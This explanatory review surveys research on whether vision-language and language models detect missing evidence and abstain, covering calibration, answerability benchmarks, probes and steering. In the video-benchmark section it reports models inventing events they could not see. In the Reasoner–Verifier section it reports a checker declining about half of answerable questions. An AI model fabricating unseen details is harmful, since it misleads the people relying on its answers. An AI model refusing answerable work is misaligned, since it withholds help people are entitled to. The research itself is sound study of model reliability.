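A model that doesn't report a useful confidence score might still decline to answer when instructed to. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2026) tested this on damaged and unfamiliar images. The figures below come from the preprint, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025), which covers six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o mini and several versions of Qwen.

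In the first test, the models sorted 1,000 ordinary photographs into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck, at increasing levels of noise, blur or other damage. Accuracy fell as the damage grew. The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to reply "unknown" if it found an image very ambiguous. The models declined more often as the images got worse, and accuracy on the images they did classify was much higher, in several cases nearly perfect.

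The instruction also worked on undamaged photographs outside the ten categories. GPT-4o mini and the two larger Qwen2.5 models rejected 97–99% of these, and at least 96% of their rejections were correct. It worked less reliably on electrocardiograms, where the models had to separate normal from abnormal heart signals and reject random line drawings. GPT-4o mini rejected all 500 drawings but also about 890 of the 1,000 real recordings.

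The wording of the prompt mattered for older models. Qwen2 7B rejected 22% of the photographs outside the ten categories when it had to answer without reasoning, and 92% when it described the image first. GPT-4o mini rejected about 97% with either prompt.

The instruction hardly helped with galaxies. The models sorted 5,000 telescope images into four shapes, and Wang and Nalisnick measured how ambiguous each image was by how much human volunteers had disagreed about it. Accuracy fell as disagreement rose, but the models did not avoid the errors by declining to answer. Wang and Nalisnick suggest that a model needs some knowledge of galaxies to detect that an image of one is ambiguous.

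That is plausible, but the two tests also differ in how visible the problem is. A model can decline to answer because heavy noise makes a photograph look damaged, without assessing whether it can still recognise the cat. A picture of an ambiguous galaxy may look undamaged. The galaxy labels are also less certain, because each is the volunteers' most popular choice. Where few volunteers agreed, an answer marked as wrong may be defensible.

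### Caption diversity

To predict where the instruction will work, Wang and Nalisnick propose a signal called caption diversity. The model describes the same image 20 times with random sampling, and a separate program turns each caption into an embedding, v. The score for n captions is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs:

D = 1 − (2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ (over pairs i < j) cos(v_i, v_j)

If three captions have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.2. This method is a form of output consistency that compares descriptions of the image instead of answers to a question.

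Caption diversity rose as the photographs became noisier, and it was higher for images that the models rejected than for those they classified. For galaxies, it stayed flat regardless of how much the volunteers had disagreed. An engineer could therefore check whether diversity rises across images of increasing difficulty, without knowing the correct answers. If it doesn't, an instruction to abstain probably won't help. For a single image, caption diversity has the same weakness as other agreement measures, because the model may miss the ambiguity every time.

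### Two small models in bad light

Ortiz removed frames and found a small change in accuracy. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, damaged images until accuracy collapsed. The study tested two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, on 100 photographs of food, with four possible names for each dish. It simulated six common faults of phone pictures, including motion blur, glare and low light, each at three levels of severity. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2-VL.

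| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC, self-reported confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Moderate low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Self-reported confidence was almost constant, averaging between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. SmolVLM gave a readable number in only one of five trial attempts, even with the best of three prompts. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than self-reported confidence did, and Ferdous concludes that the models contain information about their own errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

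The AUROC figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because some rest on very few errors. An accuracy of 99% on 100 photographs leaves one wrong answer, so an AUROC of 0.92 means only that this answer had a lower confidence score than 92% of the right ones. Severe glare is a better test because it produced 13 errors. Token probability still did better there, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. SmolVLM's results were weaker and, in several conditions, compatible with chance.

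In severe low light, Qwen2-VL's accuracy dropped by 77 percentage points, to about chance, while its self-reported confidence fell by 3 points and its token probability by 6. A threshold on either score, chosen on well-lit photographs, would have let through many wrong answers. Temperature scaling fitted to undamaged photographs raised the calibration error from 0.65 to 0.76.

In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, De Jong and Valdenegro-Toro had already studied the self-reported confidence of three commercial models on corrupted images. According to Ferdous, they found that calibration got worse as the corruption increased and that the models stayed overconfident throughout. They could not compare self-reported confidence with token probabilities because the providers did not reveal them.

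Ferdous and Ortiz seem to disagree about which score is better. In Ortiz's data, self-reported confidence rose and fell with accuracy across conditions, and token probability mostly didn't. In Ferdous's data, token probability was the better score and self-reported confidence barely changed. The results differ partly because they measured different things. Ferdous's AUROC compares answers within one condition, such as all the photographs with severe glare, while Ortiz's averages compare one condition with another. A score can do well within a condition but fail across conditions, as token probability did when Ferdous turned the lights down. The models and prompts also differed, and Ferdous notes that the near-constant self-reported confidence of 0.9 may partly come from the example answers in the prompt.

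The severe low-light result is much stronger evidence than Ortiz's that confidence can stay high while accuracy collapses, but it doesn't establish that confidence was higher than the evidence warranted. Ferdous darkened the photographs to 15% of their brightness and added noise, and a person who brightened them again might recognise many of the dishes. If so, the photographs still contained the evidence, but the model couldn't use it. The result is equally bad either way for someone relying on the answers. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before running the model, because a confidence threshold applied afterwards may not catch the problem.

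## Models that detect missing visual evidence and answer anyway

If a model's confidence score stays high after the visual evidence is gone, the model may not have detected the loss, or its hidden states may reflect the loss without affecting the answer. The score doesn't show which, so researchers try to separate the two cases with questions that can't be answered from the image. They record whether the model abstains, whether it identifies the problem when asked about it, and whether its hidden states differ from those for answerable questions.

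### How answerability tests leak

Most such tests start with ordinary questions about images and make some of them unanswerable by erasing an object, swapping the image or deleting the right option. These changes can leave traces that reveal which questions are unanswerable. For example, if every unanswerable question about a ferry came with a white box over the departure board, a program could identify those questions by looking for the box, without reading them.

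In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) looked for such traces in three existing collections. They gave the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B either the text or the image alone, and trained a probe on its hidden states to predict whether the full question was answerable.

| Collection | Probe accuracy, text only | Probe accuracy, image only | Highest accuracy on one part |
|---|---|---|---|
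| MM-UPD | 90.2% | 54.4% | 99.8%, text only |
| TUBench | 68.7% | 60.9% | 99.7%, image only |
| UNK-VQA | 54.0% | 52.6% | 61.5%, text only |

The 99.8% comes from multiple-choice questions whose makers had deleted the right option, and the deletion evidently shows in the wording. The 99.7% comes from arithmetic problems about tables with blanked-out cells. The wording in UNK-VQA seems to give away much less, since its two text-only figures are about what a program would get by always guessing the more common label.

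A leak doesn't prove that the models under test exploit it, since the probe learned from labelled examples and those models usually haven't. But a high score on a leaky test is weak evidence that a model examined the image. Similarly, a probe that seems to find "answerability" in hidden states may have detected the white boxes instead.

### How VAD-R filters out the clues

He and Chen built a new collection, VAD-R (Visual Answerability Diagnosis with Rationales), from unedited photographs:

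1. A large Qwen model wrote answerable and unanswerable questions about the photographs, with a reason for each label. After a first quality check, 30,386 questions remained.
2. A text-only probe tried to predict the labels. He and Chen kept roughly the third that it found hardest in each category, which left 8,357 questions, 4,066 of them unanswerable.
3. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, compared each unanswerable question with its photograph and scored how sure it was that the evidence was missing. Only the 926 questions that scored at least 0.8 stayed in.
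4. An equal number of answerable questions brought the total to 1,852, of which 300 form the test set.

Most of the unanswerable questions are sound, but the image doesn't show enough to answer them. In 52%, the relevant detail, such as the number on a distant blue billboard, is too small or too coarse to make out. In 44%, something hides it, and in only 9.5% is the object absent. These percentages overlap because a question can have several labels.

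New probes trained on the test questions did no better than chance, scoring 48.2% from the text and 47.6% from the images. Three hundred questions is a small sample for detecting a faint clue, though 400 were enough to detect the blanked-out tables. One person checked 100 test questions and confirmed the labels on 93.

### The same question asked two ways

He and Chen gave the test questions to eight open models and three closed ones, whose weights are not public. In one condition, they gave a model only the photograph and the question. In the other, they asked it to judge, yes or no, whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the photograph.

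| Model | Unanswerable, declined when asked directly | Unanswerable, flagged when asked to judge | Answerable, judged answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 11.4% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Three closed models, average | 16.3% | 94.9% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 86.0% |

When asked directly, the open models attempted every answerable question and the closed models attempted 98.0%. The judging prompt led the open models to reject 22.8% of the answerable questions and the closed models to reject 31.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected more than 60% of them, so its 98.7% is a poor measure of its ability to spot missing evidence.

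A greater readiness to say "unanswerable" therefore explains only part of the change. The open models flagged 78.0% of one kind of question and 22.8% of the other, whereas a model that said "unanswerable" more often at random would flag both kinds at the same rate.

Most of the difference between the two prompts could still come from how readily the models decline to answer. If each model has an internal score for answerability, and the scores for answerable and unanswerable questions follow bell curves of equal width, the judging results determine how far apart the curves are. A cut-off strict enough to catch only 11.4% of the unanswerable questions would then wrongly catch about 0.3% of the answerable ones. The open models declined none of the answerable ones, so they may tell the two kinds apart equally well under both prompts, but apply a much stricter standard for declining when the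 prompt doesn't mention that a question might be unanswerable. For the closed models, the same calculation predicts 0.1%, but they declined 2.0%, so the judging prompt may also have helped them tell the two kinds apart. The calculation is only a rough guide, and the figures are averages over quite different models.

The stricter standard makes some sense because the judging prompt asks about *reliable* answers, whereas someone who asks for the number on a billboard may want a best guess.

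The judging figures are probably also too high. Step 3 kept only questions that Qwen3.6-27B recognised as unanswerable when asked, which removed more than three-quarters of the candidates. This helps Qwen3.6-27B most, since it is one of the models tested, but questions that are easy for one model to flag are likely to be easy for others too. Qwen3.6-27B also decided which direct replies counted as declining.

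### Permission to say "I don't know"

Pramono and colleagues tested a milder hint on TRAPSBench, their collection of paired physics videos. In some pairs a wall hides the outcome, and in others the video stops before the outcome, for instance while dice are still tumbling. In a further set, the video is unchanged but the question is flawed, as in "What is the weight of the red color?"

Their score, PECS, combines accuracy on the answerable videos with the difference between two abstention rates:

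PECS = accuracy × max(0, abstention when unanswerable − abstention when answerable)

A model that is right 70% of the time and declines 40% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones scores 0.7 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.21. A model that always declines, or never does, scores 0.

With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the 16 models, at 0.292. The researchers then added an instruction to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence was insufficient. The best score rose to 0.568, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with a low reasoning budget.

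| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Declined when unanswerable | Declined when answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 72% → 71% | 30% → 86% | 1.5% → 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% → 65% | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% → 71% | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47% → 46% | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% |

This barely increased how often the large models declined answerable questions, far less than the judging prompt did on VAD-R. That is better evidence that these models can pick out unanswerable cases. The increase was much larger for the small Gemma model.

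The models typically declined faulty questions about four times as often as questions whose visual evidence was missing. On the tumbling dice and similar scenes, Qwen3-VL Instruct declined 82.3% of the faulty questions but only 12.9% of those where the video ended too soon. A reader can recognise a faulty question, such as one asking what a colour weighs, without watching the video. An average over both kinds of question would therefore overstate how often a model declines when evidence is missing.

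When the models did answer, they usually described something that was not in the video. This was true of between 87% and 99% of the roughly 100 such answers that Pramono and colleagues took from each of six models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was asked whether a hidden object reached a wall. It answered that the object entered at 1.0 seconds, hit the wall at 3.2 seconds and bounced back.

Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. It raised abstention in Gemini 2.5 Flash by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the set. But the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL declined 71.7% of the faulty questions about chaotic scenes, while the ordinary version declined 82.3%. In 24% of the reasoning version's sampled failures, the model expressed doubt in its written reasoning before giving a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same with text.

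### Adding a second model as a checker

If a model recognises missing evidence mainly when asked about it, a system could use another model to prompt it every time. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tried this in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. Their benchmark, MM-AQA, has 2,079 questions, about half of them unanswerable, adapted from university-level science problems and long documents. To make questions unanswerable, they masked or cropped images, hid pages, altered numbers, added contradictory captions and rewrote questions to ask about years that a document doesn't cover. Two vision-language models then checked each altered question, and the researchers rejected any that both models could still answer with a justification. These checkers came from the same model family as models in the test, which the researchers acknowledge as a weakness.

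In the system with a checker, a Reasoner proposes an answer and a Verifier approves it or replaces it with "I don't know". In a longer version, the Verifier can also send the answer back, for up to three rounds. The table shows results on the 553 science problems.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5: right when answerable | Claude Sonnet 4.5: declined when unanswerable | GPT-5: right when answerable | GPT-5: declined when unanswerable |
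|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 60.7% | 1.2% | 68.3% | 4.9% |
| One model, warned about wrong answers | 59.7% | 41.7% | 61.8% | 37.2% |
| Reasoner and Verifier, one pass | 38.2% | 82.9% | 53.6% | 61.7% |
| Up to three rounds | 39.3% | 77.8% | 59.1% | 45.8% |

The Verifier detected most of the unanswerable questions, but it also withheld many good answers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one-pass system declined 65% of all questions, which implies it declined about half of the answerable ones. The warning alone had barely reduced the number of questions Claude answered correctly.

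A correlation coefficient adapted to this task summarises the trade-off, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect performance. With the best prompt for each system, the Verifier raised the coefficient from 0.262 to 0.287 for Claude and from 0.197 to 0.278 for GPT-5, but lowered it from 0.111 to about zero for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Adding a second model made these systems abstain far more often, but only GPT-5 became clearly better at choosing when to abstain. Further rounds did not help, and Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models need training for abstention more than they need better prompts or more agents.

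### Answerability in the hidden states

Prompts show that a model can produce a judgement about answerability when someone asks for one. He and Chen wanted to know whether the information is there when nobody asks. For each layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. They averaged these states over the answerable training questions and over the unanswerable ones, and drew a line from the second average to the first. A new question's score is its position along that line:

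z = (h − c) · d / σ

Here h is the hidden state, c is the midpoint between the two averages, d is the unit vector along the line, and σ is a scaling constant. A positive score means the state lies on the answerable side.

They computed one direction from the judging prompts and another from the direct prompts. At layer 31, the judging direction separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.92 on states from the judging prompts and 0.90 on states from the direct prompts. In the 7B version of the model, the same comparison at layer 22 gave 0.945 and 0.940. Yet when asked directly, the first model declined only 13.3% of the unanswerable test questions, and the 7B version declined only 18.5%.

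The transfer between prompts shows that the distinction doesn't arise only because the prompt includes an instruction to make it. The distinction could still be a by-product of other information the model represents. For example, the hidden state might record the size of the departure board in the picture because the model needs it to describe the scene. Small boards are often unreadable, so a direction that tracks size would separate the two kinds of question under either prompt, even if the model doesn't use board size to decide whether to decline.

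AUROC depends only on ranking, so it would also miss a shift in which the direct prompt moved every hidden state towards "answerable" and past a fixed cut-off inside the model. He and Chen re-centre the scores for each prompt, so their measurement can't show whether this happens.

Testing a probe on a different kind of problem is a stricter test, because an incidental feature of one set of videos is less likely to help on another. Pramono and colleagues needed such a test because answerable and unanswerable videos in the same set look different, and probes trained and tested on one set were perfect from the first layer onwards. They therefore trained probes on one set and tested them on another. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe trained on videos with walls had an AUROC of 0.76 on videos that stop too early, and the reverse gave 0.88. The best result was 0.91, for a probe trained on videos with walls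 and tested on faulty questions about chaotic scenes, and the worst was 0.57. Results were similar when the researchers limited the unanswerable cases to those the model had answered anyway, so the signal doesn't come just from the cases it declined.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test labels to pick the best layer for each pair of sets. Still, most of the results are well above chance, and they held up in two other model families. These hidden states do contain information that tracks answerability across different kinds of problem, though unevenly.

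### What only an intervention can show

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. The probes on VAD-R learned from 1,226 labelled questions and reached about 91% accuracy on held-out ones, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-3B's own yes-or-no verdicts on the test set were right 74.7% of the time. Saying that the model "knows" overstates this result, because an outside classifier extracts the information better than the model does. To show that a signal affects the model's behaviour, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the behaviour changes.

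In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B. This is a separately trained network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few "features", each with its own direction, from a dictionary of 32,768. To find features linked to unanswerability, they made 25,000 multiple-choice questions with "Unanswerable" among the options. They kept the unanswerable questions on which LLaVA chose that option and the answerable ones it got right, then compared how active each feature was in the two groups.

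The method, also called Dr. No, then adds a correction to the hidden states of one layer while the model reads the prompt:

h′ = h + g × α × (v_A − v_C)

The vector v_A is the sum of the directions of the three features most associated with abstaining, and v_C is the corresponding sum for answering. The strength α is fixed in advance. The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the activity of the abstention features, so questions that already activate them are steered more strongly.

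The table shows results on UNK-VQA. The harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), is low if either accuracy is low.

| Intervention | Right when answerable | Abstains when unanswerable | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Instruction to abstain if unsure | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
| Random features | – | – | 35.6% |
| Chosen features (Dr. No) | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |
| Adding 2 to the logit of "Unanswerable" | 29.4% | 53.8% | 38.0% |

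Changing random features had almost no effect on the harmonic mean, so it matters which features the researchers change. This is causal evidence, which a probe does not provide. But in the last row, making the option "Unanswerable" more likely at the very end, without using the hidden states, gave nearly the same trade-off. (The paper's main comparison uses a smaller increase, which scored 36.3%.) The chosen features may therefore control how readily the model abstains in general, without carrying much information about which questions lack evidence. This is likely because Hasanov and colleagues selected the features by comparing questions on which the model *chose* to abstain with questions it answered.

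They also changed the wording of the option to check that the features don't simply favour the word "Unanswerable", and they report similar gains for all three wordings. For "The image does not provide enough information", they report that the harmonic mean rose from 34.8% to 38.4%. However, the accuracies they list imply that it fell from 38.4% to 36.4%, so one set of figures must be wrong.

The effect of steering also depended on why a question was unanswerable. MM-UPD measures how often a model both answers a question and declines a version of it altered to be unanswerable. Steering raised this rate from 53.4% to 57.6% when the image didn't fit the question, and from 37.2% to 45.5% when the answer options didn't. When the right option was missing, steering reached only 30.2%, compared with 41.3% for a threshold on token probabilities. He and Chen's probe could detect both kinds of faulty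 options almost perfectly from the text, so only the mismatched images, where steering gained about four points, test vision.

Pramono and colleagues also intervened by adding or subtracting the direction that separates unanswerable videos from answerable ones. They took the direction from one set of videos and applied it to another. With the "I don't know" instruction in the prompt, adding the direction raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention rate on answerable videos from 11% to 54%. Subtracting it lowered the rate on unanswerable videos from 67% to 32%.

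The effect of adding the direction depended heavily on which videos it came from. A direction taken from videos with walls made the model decline 90% of the answerable videos in the chaotic set, while one taken from the chaotic set made it decline only 2% of the answerable videos with walls at the same strength, so strength alone is evidently not enough. Under the ordinary prompt, adding the direction raised abstention on answerable videos only from 0% to 1%. Pramono and colleagues describe this as a gate between the internal signal and the output, which the instruction opens. The gate was only partial in Gemma. LLaVA-NeXT-Video had no gate, and adding the direction under the ordinary prompt raised its abstention from 13% to 50%.

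These results show that the direction can cause abstention, but not that the model normally relies on it to notice missing evidence. A direction for general hedging would have similar effects. Subtracting the direction gives stronger evidence that the model relies on it, because this suppressed abstentions the model would otherwise have made. A better test would copy this one component of the hidden state from the answerable video in a pair into its unanswerable twin and check whether the model starts to answer. Pramono and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

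### Training the decision with Rep2Act

He and Chen first tried to close the gap by training the model so that its score along the judging direction would be the same under both prompts. This raised the share of correct decisions to answer or decline to only 77.3%, from 76.7% with ordinary training on the same data. They note that switching prompts moves the hidden state about nine times as far in other directions as along this one, so matching the score leaves most of the difference in place. This small gain is also a reason to doubt that the direction determines whether the model answers, even though its AUROC is 0.90.

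Their second method, Rep2Act, trains the decision directly by requiring the model to output a token, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, before it writes its reasoning and reply.

1. A small classifier reads the hidden states of the later layers at the end of the prompt and gives a probability that the question is answerable. He and Chen train this part alone first, with the rest of the model fixed.
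2. The model's own output gives a second probability, from the logits of the tokens A and U. Training penalises the model unless the correct token leads by at least 1. If A should win and leads by only 0.3, the penalty is 0.7.
3. The reply must fit the decision. During training, the software runs each example twice, once after the correct token and once after the wrong one. It adds a penalty unless the correct reasoning and reply are sufficiently more probable after the correct token.
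4. In use, the system takes a weighted average of the two probabilities. If it is at least 0.5, the software inserts A, and otherwise U. The model then writes the rest.

The 3B model weights the two equally, so probabilities of 0.3 from the classifier and 0.6 from the output average 0.45, and the model declines to answer. The 7B model gives the classifier a weight of only 0.15, so the same probabilities average 0.555, and it answers.

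On the VAD-R test set, correct decisions rose from 56.7% to 86.3% for the 3B model and from 59.3% to 88.7% for the 7B model. The 3B model declined 86.0% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 86.7% of the answerable ones. Accuracy on three standard tests of image understanding changed by less than one percentage point.

Ordinary training on detailed replies achieved about two-thirds of the 3B model's gain, reaching 77.7%. Sorting the questions was easier still. A classifier on the untrained 7B model's first-token logits got 87.3% right, against 88.3% for Rep2Act. The classifier approach was weaker at explaining refusals. After a fixed opening that announced a refusal, the 3B model claimed that there was no blue billboard in the picture, whereas Rep2Act gave the right reason, that the billboard was too far away to read.

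The trained decision carried over poorly to other datasets. On UNK-VQA, the 3B model classified 55.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 53.8% for labelling them all unanswerable. Its AUROC was 0.58 there and 0.57 on TUBench. He and Chen emphasise that, with TUBench's official prompts, the model's F1 score of 53.3% beat GPT-4o's 52.2%, but labelling every question unanswerable would have scored about 65%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions labelled unanswerable that really are) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that get that label).

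TUBench includes geometry problems and screenshots of code, which a 3B model may not understand well enough to tell what is missing. That explanation fits UNK-VQA less well, because UNK-VQA uses everyday photographs. The signal that He and Chen found in the hidden states may be largely specific to the kinds of missing evidence in VAD-R, which are mostly small or hidden details.

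## Whether language models use their confidence when they abstain

When software applies a confidence threshold, the software decides whether to abstain. A model can also reply "I don't know" by itself, and that decision may not depend on its confidence. For example, a model might decline every question about harbour dues because it was trained on many examples of declining them. It might also have low confidence on these questions because it has little information about harbour dues. Its abstentions would then coincide with low confidence without depending on it.

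Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to find out whether confidence really drives the decision. In their account, a model forms an answer with some confidence C and then compares C with a threshold T:

probability of abstaining = σ((T − C) / τ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 when C equals T. The constant τ sets how sharply the model switches from abstaining to answering as its confidence rises. If T is 0.8 and τ is 0.05, the model abstains on 88% of the questions for which its confidence is 0.7, and on 12% of those for which it is 0.9. If τ is 0.2, the figures are 62% and 38%. The formula describes the model's behaviour, not how the network produces it. If the formula is right, changing either C or T should change how often the model abstains, and the researchers tried both.

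### Confidence measured without an option to abstain

They turned 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of hard factual questions, into multiple-choice questions with four options. The models had to pick one. Confidence was the model's probability for the option it chose, after temperature scaling on another 1,000 questions. GPT-4o got 63.7% right.

This *forced-choice confidence* comes from a run in which the model could not abstain. This matters because once "abstain" is a fifth option, the five probabilities have to add up to 1, so a model that is likely to abstain for any reason has less probability left for the real answers. Its high chance of abstaining would then make its confidence look low, even if low confidence was not what led it to abstain.

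### Free abstention

The models then answered the same questions with a fifth reply available, which the prompt instructed them to choose if they found no clearly correct answer. The prompt also included the warning that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options", although every question had a correct answer. GPT-4o chose the fifth reply on 56.6% of the questions.

Forced-choice confidence predicted these abstentions better than three other measures: the question's difficulty (GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with the options shuffled), how closely text retrieved from outside the model matched the question, and the question's topic and wording (summarised in ten numbers by an embedding). In a regression with all of these, confidence had an effect about nine times as large as any other measure. Raising confidence by 0.1 lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage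 points.

But the rivals were weak, and confidence explains only a small part of the behaviour. The fit of such a regression is often given as a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.019 for difficulty, 0.017 for topic and wording, 0.005 for retrieved text and 0.106 for confidence. With everything included, it reached 0.139. To put this another way, someone who knows only GPT-4o's overall abstention rate can assign an average probability of 50% to what it did on each question. Knowing its confidence as well raises that to 54%. (Both are geometric averages.)

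Kumaran and colleagues estimate GPT-4o's implicit threshold, the confidence at which it abstains half the time, at about 77%. The switch from abstaining to answering is gradual (τ is about 0.2), so GPT-4o would still decline about a quarter of the questions on which its confidence was 97%. The 77% estimate depends on the choice of regression. The supplement's coefficients for the regression on confidence alone give 2.746 / 4.871, or 56%, and the 77% seems to come from the regression with all the predictors.

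### How well the models chose

If a model uses its confidence to decide when to abstain, the answers it still gives should be much more accurate. GPT-4o withheld more than half of its answers, but its accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. The table compares each model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer with its estimated accuracy if it had answered the same number of questions, picking those where its forced-choice confidence was highest.

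| Model | Implied threshold | Coverage | Accuracy, forced choice | Accuracy when free to abstain | Estimated accuracy, ranking by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 43.4% | 63.7% | 69.1% | 82% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 74% | 18.0% | 67.7% | 76.7% | 86% |
| Qwen 80B | 68% | 56.2% | 65.8% | 71.4% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38% | 72.8% | 55.1% | 57.1% | 60% |

The estimates are rough. They assume that confidence in right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width, spaced to fit the AUROC figures in the supplement. For GPT-4o, the supplement gives an AUROC of 0.746, but the main text gives 0.90, which would raise the estimate from 82% to 94%. The accuracies for Qwen and Gemma are calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers that Kumaran and colleagues report. Kumaran and colleagues also state higher accuracies, 73.1% for Qwen and 60.5% for Gemma, which don't match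 those shares. If 60.5% is correct, Gemma's choices were about as good as choices based on the ranking would have been.

When GPT-4o was free to abstain, it gave 229 fewer wrong answers and 337 fewer right ones, a drop of 566 in total. Withholding 566 answers at random would have removed about 205 wrong ones. GPT-4o therefore did only slightly better than chance at choosing which answers to withhold, even though its token probabilities contained enough information to do much better. An operator with access to those probabilities should probably apply the threshold outside the model.

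The prompt may be partly responsible, because option 5 is ambiguous. A model may choose it because it doesn't know the answer, or because it knows the answer but can't find it in the list. In the second case, a model forced to pick one of the other four options would also have low confidence, so low forced-choice confidence would predict choosing 5 for either reason.

The paper's sample question, about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, suggests that this could have happened. The option marked as correct is "Michael Sugeno", but the recipient was Michio Sugeno. If the dataset contains the same error, a model that knew the answer and had just read a warning about questions with no correct option had a good reason to choose 5.

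### Steering confidence in Gemma

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues edited the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B, a method called activation steering:

1. They took a separate set of questions that Gemma had answered correctly with the abstention option available.
2. For each one, they computed a margin, which is the probability of the best real option minus the probability of abstaining.
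3. They averaged the hidden states at the end of the prompt over 25 questions with a wide margin, and did the same for 25 with a narrow margin. Each of the four options was the chosen answer about equally often in both groups.
4. Subtracting the second average from the first gave a "high-confidence" vector for each layer. Its negative was the "low-confidence" vector.
5. They scaled the vector to 3% of the typical size of a hidden state, multiplied it by a strength between 0.5 and 2, and added it to one layer at a time while Gemma read 500 new questions.

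Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The effect peaked at layer 31 of 62, which suggests that steering changed something before the final output.

The steering could have worked by changing Gemma's confidence or by changing how readily it abstains at a given confidence. A mediation analysis estimated how much of the effect came through each route. It measured the first by the change in the margin, which is the best option's probability minus that of abstaining. It measured the second by how much the chance of abstaining changed while the best option's probability stayed the same. The analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect to the change in confidence and 26.2% to the change in how readily Gemma abstains.

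Part of this result follows from the method itself. Gemma always gave the reply with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative. The steering vector therefore points from questions on which Gemma nearly abstained to questions on which it was far from abstaining. Adding the vector could change the abstention rate without changing Gemma's confidence in its answers. The mediation analysis has the same flaw, because the margin is more the decision itself, expressed as a number, than a cause of it. Anything that made Gemma more likely to choose 5 would count as redistributed confidence.

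Kumaran and colleagues defend their choice of vector by arguing that steering works best with vectors from the setting where they will be applied, and that confidence only feeds into a decision when abstention is available. They also controlled for several other explanations. They built the vector only from questions Gemma had answered correctly, so it can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. When they added question difficulty to the mediation analysis, the share attributed to redistributed confidence was 71.0%, or 70.5% with a difficulty score based on Gemma's own accuracy. These checks are useful, but none of them removes the probability of abstaining from either the vector or the margin. Kumaran and colleagues also don't report the effect of random vectors of the same size.

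The vector probably does carry some information about confidence, because the two groups of questions differed more in confidence than in the probability of abstaining. Confidence in the best option averaged 0.64 in one group and 0.29 in the other, while the probability of abstaining averaged 0.12 and 0.27. A cleaner experiment would build the vector from the forced-choice run, which has no abstention option to influence it, and then apply it when abstention is available.

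Steering also changed how often Gemma answered much more than it changed how often its answers were right. Gemma got 53.7% of its answers right when it answered 93% of the questions, and 59.2% when it answered 33.5%. By the same rough estimate as in the table, keeping the most confident third of its forced-choice answers would have given an accuracy of about 67%.

### Telling the model which threshold to use

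In the last experiment, the researchers varied T instead of C. They prompted the model to rate its chance of being right without writing the number down, then to answer if the rating was above T% and otherwise reply 5 to ask an all-knowing model for help. They ran all 1,000 questions at each value of T from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 points.

All four models responded to the instruction, abstaining more often as T rose. Their confidence also helped to predict which questions they declined, beyond what T predicted. For GPT-4o, T alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.105, and adding forced-choice confidence raised it to 0.241.

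To see how the models weighed the two, Kumaran and colleagues worked out the instructed threshold at which a model would abstain half the time, given its confidence. Leaving difficulty aside, this is

T₅₀ = shift + scale × confidence

A calibrated model that did exactly what the prompt asked would have a shift of 0 and a scale of 1.

| Model | Shift | Scale | T₅₀ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
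| Exact obedience | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| GPT-4o | −97.6 | 1.80 | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | −52.3 | 1.49 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | −8.5 | 1.05 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.0 | 0.66 | 54% |

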